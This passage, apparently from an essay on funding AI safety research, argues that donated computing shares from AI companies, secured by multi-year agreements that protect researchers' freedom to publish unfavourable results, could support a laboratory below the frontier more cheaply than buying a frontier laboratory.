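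Donated computing could also be enough for a laboratory below the frontier. One per cent of OpenAI's estimated computing power equals about 17,000 H100s, more than the 10,000 chips in the open-weight laboratory's budget. To train frontier models, even the cheaper frontier laboratory would need donations 44 to 104 times as large as Nvidia's yearly pledge. Donors with influence over AI companies, including founders who still hold much of the stock, might therefore do more for safety research by negotiating for a small, guaranteed share of a company's chips than by trying to buy a frontier laboratory. The agreement would need to last several years and let the researchers publish unfavourable results, because a company that could take back its chips at any time could put pressure on them over what they wrote.
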